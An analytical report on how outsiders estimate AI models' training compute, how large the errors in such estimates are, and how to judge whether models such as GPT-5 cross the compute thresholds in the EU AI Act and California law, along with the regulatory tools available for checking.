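The best evidence on how closely operation counts and hardware counts agree is a comparison of 23 models in Epoch AI's database, which Erben and colleagues reproduce. The models' developers had disclosed enough to make both estimates. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R² was 0.897, meaning that one set of estimates accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other.

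The R² is less impressive than it looks, because it rises with the spread in the models' compute. If the models' compute typically differed from the average by a factor of ten, an R² of 0.897 on a logarithmic scale would still leave a typical gap of about a factor of two.

If each gap is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, the average of 1.4 and standard deviation of 0.68 are only possible if at least one pair differed by at least about 2.5 times. Yet Erben and colleagues also write that the methods differ by a factor of two at most, citing a 2022 guide by Epoch AI. The guide compared the methods on "a few models", found a largest gap of 1.7, and concluded only that they tend to be within a factor of two. An analyst should treat a factor of two as normal and allow for larger gaps.

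For two well-documented models, estimates from GPU-hours are about 1.2 times the operation counts, a gap of the usual size. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, according to the programmer Simon Willison. At 40% utilisation, that many H100-hours would give 4.4×10^25 FLOP, compared with an operation count of 3.8×10^25. The same assumption gives 4.0×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. Both hardware estimates are a little high because the operation counts imply lower utilisation, about 35% for Llama and 33% for DeepSeek.

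All these developers disclosed their inputs, so the comparison shows that the arithmetic works. It gives little evidence of how accurate estimates are when an outsider has to guess a model's size, data and chips. Both counts miss anything the developer left out of its description, such as privately generated training data. Where a hardware count uses the developer's own utilisation figure, some of the agreement is automatic.

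### Estimates tested by later disclosures

A better test is to compare an estimate with a figure the developer published afterwards. There seems to be only one clear case, and it covers only post-training. The table also includes two xAI models that might have provided tests but haven't so far.

| Model and quantity | Outside estimate | Later disclosure | Estimate ÷ disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
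| DeepSeek-R1, post-training chip time | 697,000 H800-hours | 147,000 H800-hours | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training operations | 8×10^23 FLOP | About 1.0×10^23 FLOP, if utilisation was 20% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all training | 4.1×10^24 FLOP | About 3.4×10^24 FLOP | 1.2 |
| Grok-2, all training | 3.0×10^25 FLOP | Weights, but no token count | Unknown |
| Grok-3, all training | 4.6×10^26 FLOP | None found | Unknown |

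#### DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025, Erdil estimated that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went to post-training. That September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips. According to CTV News, this was the first estimate of R1's training cost that DeepSeek had released.

*DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the model's training, breaks down the chip-hours used. R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 chip-hours. Creating data for fine-tuning took 5,000 and R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000. That is about 12 days on 512 chips, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

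The estimate was too high whether the 20% referred to chip time or operations. As a share of chip time, it implies that post-training took 697,000 hours on top of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million, but it took 147,000. As a share of operations, it implies about 8×10^23 FLOP, and the chips would have had to run at about 150% of their 16-bit peak to do that in 147,000 hours. Even at 20% utilisation, which is high for reinforcement learning, they would have done only 1.0×10^23 FLOP.

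The estimate of R1's total compute was only about 1.2 times too high, despite an eightfold error in the post-training estimate, because post-training was a small part of the total. The same error would matter far more for a model that used most of its compute after pre-training.

The disclosed figure is also an imperfect benchmark. It comes from DeepSeek's own accounts and leaves out the base model. DeepSeek also used A100 chips to prepare experiments with a smaller prototype, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Developers can make mistakes in their own figures, as the Thomson accounts suggest.

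#### Grok-2 and Grok-3

Epoch AI estimated Grok-2's training compute at 3.0×10^25 FLOP from the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. xAI released the model's weights in August 2025. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* lists 268 billion total parameters and eight experts. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* page records that xAI published no training code or information about the training data.

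The release allows only a partial check of Epoch AI's estimate. If all 268 billion parameters were active, the estimate would require about 19 trillion training tokens. But the model is a mixture of experts, so fewer parameters are active and it would need more tokens. At 36 trillion tokens, the highest count in the earlier comparison of disclosed datasets, the model would need 139 billion active parameters, or just over half the total, to match the estimate. With a quarter of its parameters active, it would need 75 trillion tokens.

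Either xAI trained Grok-2 on an unusually large number of tokens or Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat high. Someone with the released files can calculate the active parameters, but only xAI can supply the token count. There is also some doubt about which version xAI released, since Beebom calls the model Grok 2.5 and the index calls it Grok 2.

Releasing Grok-3's weights would provide another partial check on outside estimates. Musk said they would be out by about February 2026, according to Beebom, but in May Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page still listed the model as closed.

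OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models don't help test the accuracy of outside estimates. They were new models when OpenAI released them in August 2025, so nobody had estimated the compute of an earlier closed version.

The closest thing to a broader test is Epoch AI's cross-validation of its benchmark-based estimates, which were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch held out figures that developers had already disclosed and compared its estimates with them, so the result is also better evidence about open developers than about secretive ones.

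### Revisions and disagreements

Where no disclosure exists, disagreements between estimates at least give a minimum for the uncertainty.

The discrepancy for Grok-3 is fairly small. Tom's Hardware reported Musk's statement that pre-training Grok-3 took ten times as much compute as Grok-2. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 by ten gives 3.0×10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's own figure for Grok-3 is 4.6×10^26, or about 15 times Grok-2's. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the lower figure would take 88 days and the higher one 135. Both fit between July 2024, when xAI's cluster reached that size, and the model's release in February 2025, so the timeline doesn't show which figure is right. Musk's ratio may also be rounded or exclude post-training.

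Whether Inflection-2.5 falls above or below the European threshold depends on which of two pieces of evidence is used. Its developer, Inflection AI, said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4×10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. But Inflection AI had already reported 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model used at least as much and listed it at 10^25.

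If both of Inflection AI's statements are accurate and Epoch AI's assumption is right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP, about 20% above Epoch AI's estimate. That would support the estimate, which otherwise depends on second-hand reports about the hardware. However, Inflection AI may have based its own estimate of GPT-4's compute on the same reports.

Epoch AI also appears to have lowered one of its most prominent estimates, the one for GPT-4.5, which would have moved the model from above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to below it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited Epoch AI's data for two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP. In Epoch AI's later list, Grok-3 is the only model released by April 2025 with a figure that high. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is listed at 6.4×10^25 and was most likely the second model.

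Such revisions are easy to miss because Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to the database's documentation and display, but not to the figures for individual models. Anyone who relies on an entry should save a dated copy. Some entries were provisional from the start, such as the one for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI calculated while Meta was still training the model.

Vague statements about cost leave even more room for disagreement. One analyst might take Anthropic's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mean $30 million, assume $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, and get 8.0×10^24 FLOP. Another might assume $80 million, $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation, and get 7.1×10^25 FLOP. Each assumption is plausible, but the results differ ninefold and fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. Anthropic made a similar comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Epoch AI gives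 a range from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

### What the error bands mean

Epoch AI's 90% intervals are a factor of 3 for entries labelled "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". If these intervals are right, the true value should fall within them for about nine entries in ten.

Epoch AI assigns its confidence labels by judgement, according to its guide to estimation. It labels a figure Confident if the developer reported it directly or if only the utilisation had to be guessed. An ambiguity that could change the estimate by a factor of four, such as an unknown number format, can move an entry to Likely.

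GPT-4, whose inputs are second-hand, is the guide's example of a Speculative entry. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either side of 2.1×10^25 FLOP gives a range from about 7×10^23 to 7×10^26 FLOP. The reported chips and training time suggest a much narrower range, perhaps because the label describes the least certain of an entry's figures and OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data.

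Epoch AI uses different labels in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Of the 33 models, 9 are labeled high-precision, 14 low-precision (including GPT-4) and 10 speculative. The list doesn't include a mapping from these labels to the intervals in the database, so "high-precision" doesn't necessarily mean within a factor of three. Grok-2 and Grok-3 are both labeled high-precision, although xAI hasn't published a parameter count and token count for either.

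Eight of the speculative entries have no figure at all. For the other 25 models on the list, the width of the band makes a great difference:

| Error allowed in either direction | Models whose whole range is above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 of 25 |
| 10 times | 2 of 25 |
| 31 times | 1 of 25 (Grok-3) |

This treats all the estimates as equally uncertain, which overstates the uncertainty for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer published the inputs. But it shows why the bands need to be the right width.

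Nobody appears to have tested how often the true values fall inside Epoch AI's 90% intervals. Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals in June 2024, according to the changelog, which lists no such test. The automated sorting of models by number format is one of the few parts of the process with a published error rate, and it was wrong for 4% of a 192-model test set.

A proper test would need many models for which Epoch AI published an estimate before the developer disclosed the figure. Ten would be too few, because even if the intervals were exactly right, there would be a 35% chance that all ten true values fell inside them, and one or two misses would also be unremarkable. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't count as a test, since the estimate was for the share of compute spent on post-training, not a labelled entry for the whole model.

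The test would also have to exclude figures that developers reported directly. These are almost certain to fall within a factor of three, so including them could make the intervals look reliable even if they were far too narrow for closed models.

### The leading models of 2026

As of early October 2026, neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published a training compute figure for any of the year's leading closed models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no entries after mid-2025. In July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, probably mainly because outsiders could not estimate the compute of later runs.

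The last estimates before the gap were based on other estimates. Epoch AI started from its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had estimated from benchmarks. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model, and that Claude Opus 4, as the larger model, must have taken more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 FLOP but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, a range that includes California's threshold.

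Errors accumulate in such a chain. If each step could independently be off by a factor of three, the combined range after three steps is about a factor of seven in either direction. Extending the chain to the models of 2026 would add steps, with no disclosed figure along the way to correct the estimate.

Extra estimates for the same model don't necessarily add evidence. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and a cost of $490 million. These work out to about 1.26 kilowatt-hours and $2 per H100-hour, both ordinary values. But all three estimates depend on the same scaling-up from Grok 3, so if the chip-hours are wrong, the energy and cost are probably wrong too.

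The training-data summaries that the AI Act requires have added less than they might have. Maynard, who compared the published filings on his blog, found that providers choose one of three size bands for text:

| Size of text training data | Models in the band |
|---|---|
| More than 10 trillion tokens | 6 |
| 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | 5 |
| Less than 1 billion tokens | 0 |

GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro family are all in the top band, which has no upper limit. So is SmolLM3-3B, a small open model whose pre-training took only about 2×10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the European threshold. The band therefore gives a minimum number of tokens but can't distinguish a leading model from a small one. The filing alone would place a model's pre-training above 10^26 FLOP only if the model had at least 1.7 trillion active parameters, and none of the first four models' developers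 has published an active parameter count.

Information about whole companies has improved. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates, with 90% intervals, of how much computing power the large AI companies have. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

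At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is 50 times the Californian threshold. This is too high to be a useful upper limit on the compute used to train any one model.

The gap also affects counts of models above a threshold. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so a developer that starts disclosing less may no longer be counted even if it is training larger models. A flat count above 10^26 FLOP would therefore be poor evidence that few such models exist.

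Forecasts based on the database have the same weakness. Kumar and Manning left out the 2024 data because the database lags a few months behind new releases. They tested their forecasting model on 2020–2023, but they compared the results with the same database, so the test can show whether the model reproduces the trend but not whether the database's compute figures are correct.

An outsider must therefore estimate the training compute of a leading 2026 model from old figures and company-level totals. Often there is no published estimate to compare the result with, and there is no sign yet of a disclosure that would test it.

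### Which errors are largest

The table ranks the main sources of error by the largest change each has made to an estimate in the cases and worked examples so far. "Too high" and "too low" refer to the estimate of training compute.

| Source of error | Size and direction |
|---|---|
| Using total instead of active parameters | 6 to 31 times too high |
| Treating a company's whole stock of chips as the training cluster | 11 to 21 times too high |
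| Using a benchmark curve that is a year old | 3 to 20 times too high |
| Converting a vague remark about cost | Ninefold range |
| Leaving out post-training | From under 1% to nearly 7 times too low |
| Estimating from benchmark scores with a current curve | 2.2 times on average, up to about 5, either way |
| Choosing the wrong peak speed for the chip | 2 to 4 times, usually too high |
| Missing privately generated training data | Up to 4 times too low |
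| Guessing the token count from other developers' models | About a threefold range |
| Guessing utilisation in pre-training | Usually 25%, up to 50%, either way |
| Ignoring the extra cost of long texts | About 6% too low for Llama 3.1 405B |

Some of these errors are mistakes an analyst can avoid by reading the sources carefully, such as confusing total with active parameters, or the sparse speed on a chip's datasheet with the dense speed. The others come from missing information, and more careful arithmetic won't reduce them.

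Estimates based on hardware tend to be too high and those based on operation counts too low, but averaging the two doesn't reliably cancel the errors. The average can look reasonable even when neither method describes the model well.

For a closed model, one reliable statement of the number of training tokens or the chips used in the run would improve an estimate more than any refinement of the formulas. Changing assumed utilisation from 40% to 35% lowers an estimate by only an eighth, while an unknown token count gives a threefold range.

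## From an estimate to a finding about the threshold

An estimate and its error band give a probability that a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. The usual calculation treats the error as symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the true figure is as likely to be three times the estimate as a third of it. This suits compute estimates because analysts produce them by multiplying uncertain quantities, such as parameters and tokens, or chips and hours.

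### The chance of exceeding a threshold

Let E be the central estimate, T the threshold and k the factor of the 90% interval. A k of 3 means that the interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times it. If the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, and the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold is

P = Φ(1.645 × ln(E ÷ T) ÷ ln(k))

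Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the mean, which spreadsheets calculate as NORM.S.DIST(x, TRUE).

For a central estimate of 6×10^24 FLOP with a threefold interval, and the European threshold of 10^25, the expression in brackets is 1.645 × (−0.511) ÷ 1.099, or about −0.765. This gives a 22% chance that training compute exceeded the threshold. With a tenfold interval, the chance is 36%. The table gives other cases, using the three intervals that Epoch AI attaches to its confidence labels.

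| Central estimate ÷ threshold | Threefold interval | Tenfold interval | 31-fold interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 36% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 87% |

A wider interval around a compute estimate moves the probability that the model exceeded the threshold towards 50%. Neither a developer with a low but very rough estimate nor a critic with a high one can therefore show which side of the threshold the model is on.

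For a 95% chance that a model exceeds the threshold, the central estimate E must be k times the threshold T, because the expression in brackets equals 1.645 when ln(E ÷ T) equals ln(k). For the European threshold, E would have to be 3×10^25 FLOP with a threefold interval, 10^26 with a tenfold one and 3.1×10^26 with a 31-fold one. For a 95% chance that the model is below the threshold, E must be T divided by k, which gives 3.3×10^24, 10^24 and 3.2×10^23 FLOP for the same intervals.

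An analyst doesn't have to use 95%. A 22% chance is enough to justify asking a developer a question, but far too low to support a headline saying the developer broke the law.

The formula works only if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A count of pre-training operations is usually too low, so the analyst should add the missing compute before calculating the probability. If post-training and private data generation probably added 2×10^24 FLOP to the 6×10^24 in the example, the chance that the model exceeded the threshold rises from 22% to 37% with a threefold interval. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes such as using total parameters instead of active ones.

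Probabilities can help estimate how many models in a group exceed the threshold, even when they can't establish whether any particular model does. If each of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out had a 20% chance of being above 10^25 FLOP, we would expect about four to be above it, but outsiders couldn't identify which ones.

### When a limit is enough

Some findings can be stated without a probability. Meta's published figures put Llama 3.1 405B at nearly four times the European threshold from pre-training alone, so the only remaining question is whether those figures are correct.

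An upper limit takes more care because it has to hold under every assumption. An H100 can perform at most about 7.1×10^18 operations an hour, its 8-bit peak. So a developer that used fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have reached 10^25 FLOP, and one that used fewer than 14 million can't have reached 10^26, whatever its utilisation. The hours must include all the work that counts under the law, including the training of any base model the developer started from.

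A limit above the threshold can still improve an estimate. If the developer in the first example had too few chips to exceed 1.5×10^25 FLOP, cutting off the part of the curve above that figure would lower the chance of exceeding the threshold from 22% to 15%.

### GPT-5 and the threshold of 10^26

Outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, training data or chip-hours.

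An analyst who estimated GPT-5's training compute from its name would have guessed far too high. Earlier GPT generations were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training.

Reports attribute a much lower figure, about 6.6×10^25 FLOP, to Epoch AI. This figure is best treated as provisional because Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no total for GPT-5 and calls the exact numbers uncertain, and GPT-5 is missing from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

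#### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's explanation starts with a change in post-training. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By a rough estimate, these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

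In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. This explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. The proposed reason is that OpenAI lacked the time. Experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive, good post-training data takes time to prepare, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

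The argument is plausible, but it is an inference from OpenAI's incentives, not a measurement. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It also points out that a larger model may have generated training data for a smaller one.

#### How much GPT-4.5 used

The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 helps only if the figure for GPT-4.5 is reliable. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4×10^25 FLOP, slightly below the figure in circulation for GPT-5, so at least one of the two figures, or the claim that GPT-5 used less, must be wrong.

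The hardware evidence suggests that the list is too low. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gives 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 and a run of 90 to 165 days. The ends of each range are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which at 40% utilisation give

63,000 × (1.05×10^7) × (9.89×10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6×10^26 FLOP

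The low ends of both ranges still give 1.2×10^26, which would fall below 10^26 only if utilisation were under 33%. Epoch AI says it has better evidence for the cluster and the duration than for the number of operations, so the hardware-based estimate deserves more weight than the 6.4×10^25 figure. GPT-4.5 therefore probably exceeded California's threshold, and GPT-5 could have exceeded it too, even if it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

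#### The probability for GPT-5

The table shows the formula's results for 6.6×10^25 FLOP. The results in the third column also depend on the assumptions that GPT-5 used less than 2.6×10^26 FLOP and that this limit is exact.

| 90% interval | Chance of exceeding 10^26 | Same, if below 2.6×10^26 | Chance of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 27% | 25% | Over 99% |
| Tenfold | 38% | 26% | 91% |
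| 31-fold | 42% | 22% | 82% |

With the upper limit, the chance is about one in four whichever interval the analyst chooses, because the limit removes more of the curve when the interval is wide. Applying the limit would count the same evidence twice if the estimate of 6.6×10^25 already relies on the comparison with GPT-4.5.

The central estimate matters more than the width of the interval. If GPT-5 had cost the $22 million in the illustration, then at the $7 million per 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite, its training would have used about 3.1×10^25 FLOP. The chance that it exceeded 10^26 FLOP would then be 4% with a threefold interval and 20% with a tenfold one.

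GPT-5 is therefore more likely below than above California's threshold, but only the version of the calculation based on an illustrative budget comes near 95% confidence. The same evidence supports much more confidence that the model is above the European threshold.

#### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to "frontier models" as California defines them and to models with systemic risk under the AI Act. OpenAI contrasts it with its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. To apply the newer framework, OpenAI has to know which of its models are above each threshold. But the framework's existence doesn't establish that GPT-5 is in either category.

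In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A company can comply with the law because it meets the duties or because the duties don't apply, so we can't infer the model's training compute from this statement. If OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex by training GPT-5 further, the model's total training compute is at least as high as GPT-5's, but the shared name doesn't prove that OpenAI made it this way.

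Whether GPT-5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP also matters less to OpenAI's legal position than it might seem. Training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California, and OpenAI probably already did that with GPT-4.5.

### Ways to act on a doubt

#### Asking the developer

The easiest step is to ask the developer for the chip type, the number of active parameters, and the chip-hours and tokens processed in each training stage. A credible statement that GPT-5's entire training took fewer than 14 million H100-hours would settle whether it crossed California's threshold.

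A developer should have these numbers early. According to Erben and colleagues, it has a rough parameter count and knows the maximum available compute 3 to 12 months before training, knows the planned amount of data 1 to 3 months before, and has a final configuration in the last two weeks. A developer that claims not to know its compute after training has finished is therefore hard to believe. Erben and colleagues recommend that notifications to the Commission include the cluster's specifications, the expected utilisation and number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration.

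#### Comparing two reports

Erben and colleagues want providers to report both a hardware-based count and an operation-based count of training compute. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs to each formula.

A tenfold gap is a warning sign but not proof. Thomson Reuters' accounts differed twelvefold for one training stage, apparently because of a mistake that made the total look larger. The test also misses smaller errors that matter near a threshold. A provider could report 9×10^24 FLOP by one method and 2×10^25 by the other, a gap of just over twofold. And because the provider supplies both sets of inputs, it could falsify them consistently.

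#### Cloud records

Cloud companies have records that don't depend on the developer's word. For billing and monitoring, they log which chips a customer used, for how long, and how the network connected them. A customer that used tens of thousands of connected chips for several months was probably training a large model. Erben and colleagues note that these records give only an upper limit on the size of the run. Data on activity within the cluster make the estimate more precise, but it remains an upper limit.

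OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, so Microsoft should be able to supply such a limit. But Microsoft's close commercial ties with OpenAI make it a less independent source than an ordinary cloud company. Developers can also divide a run among several cloud companies, and the Commission would need help from other governments for the roughly three quarters of data centres that are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures.

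To find undeclared training runs, governments could require cloud companies to identify customers that rent more than a set amount of compute, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. The US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 contained a similar rule for foreign customers training highly capable models. Chips that log their own activity would give stronger evidence, but the technology isn't ready, and it would need worldwide cooperation.

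#### Whistleblowers, complaints and alerts

An employee who has seen the training logs can confirm whether a model crossed the threshold, while outsiders can only estimate how much compute it used. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the protections of the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has a tool for receiving reports. Erben and colleagues recommend ensuring that these protections also cover staff at cloud companies.

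Article 89 gives firms that build on a general-purpose model the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. A well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq, but it doesn't establish a breach. A compute estimate supports a complaint better if it includes a central figure, an interval and a list of the activities counted.

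Separately, under Article 90, the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, but the panel doesn't have to prove that the model is above 10^25 FLOP. For a model with strong capabilities trained on 9×10^24 FLOP, an alert may work better than an argument about compute.

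#### Binding requests

The Commission's strongest tool for this purpose is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can use it to demand the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, including the compute figure and the training time. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. A provider that ignores it or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

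If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. An evaluation can show a model's capabilities but not how many operations went into training it, so the documents matter more in a dispute about compute.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. They came in two sets:

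- The first asked about safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.
- The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It also asked how they comply with EU copyright rules.

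Mondaq doesn't describe either set as concerning training compute, and reports no findings or penalties from them. The second set could still help outside analysts a little, because a published summary includes a size range for the training data. The ranges are too broad to settle a close case.

### What a correct figure leaves open

Even an exact compute figure wouldn't show that a provider had broken the law. An outsider would also need to know whether the provider had notified the Commission, information that is confidential, and whether the Commission had accepted an argument that the model isn't among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider will struggle to make that argument before training, when there is no model to test, though it can compare the planned design with existing models.

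A figure below 10^25 FLOP doesn't rule out the EU's systemic-risk obligations, since the Commission can still designate the model. A figure above 10^26 doesn't show whether the developer has enough revenue to fall under California's heavier duties. Neither figure measures how dangerous the model is.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may do little to reduce real risks. Erben and colleagues summarise five of her objections and reply to each.

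Hooker's central objection is that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones. The reply is that the Commission can designate capable models below the threshold, so the threshold only has to catch those at the top. GPT-5 supports Hooker's point, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and search on what was probably less compute. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The reply therefore depends on regulators noticing capable models by means other than compute.

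Hooker also calls the thresholds arbitrary, because neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that lawmakers should explain their reasoning, and propose choosing a number that singles out the most advanced models. This justifies a method for setting the threshold but not the current European figure, which they would raise to 10^26 FLOP. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6×10^25 FLOP, so the higher threshold would have missed many models that led the field in 2024 and 2025, probably including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

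On measurement, Hooker objects that the rules don't specify how to treat low-precision numbers and newer architectures. Erben and colleagues answer that hardware-based counts stay consistent whatever the design. This is too optimistic, because using a chip's 8-bit peak speed instead of its 16-bit peak speed can double an estimate. The Commission's later guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the number format. This addresses the legal definition but not the difficulty of measuring compute from outside.

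She further objects that training compute ignores data quality and better training methods, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date. The reply to both is to keep adjusting the threshold, preferably through a permanent expert body. But the reasons for adjustment conflict. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous capabilities then take less compute, while a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to defend itself against a given capability are reasons to raise it. Frequent changes would also make planning harder for developers, and some might time their disclosures to influence the next change. The European threshold hasn't changed since lawmakers chose it, so her objection still applies to the current law.

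The best argument for a compute threshold is that the alternatives have worse problems. A threshold based on training cost would measure nearly the same thing, but regulators would have to decide whether salaries and experiments count. A fixed dollar threshold would also allow more compute over time, because a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much each year. The $7 million that pays for 10^25 FLOP today would pay for 1.8×10^25 in two years.

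Benchmarks measure capability more directly than compute does, and Erben and colleagues think regulators could use a varied set of tests alongside compute. But developers can manipulate benchmark scores, and regulators can't run the tests until the model exists. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins.
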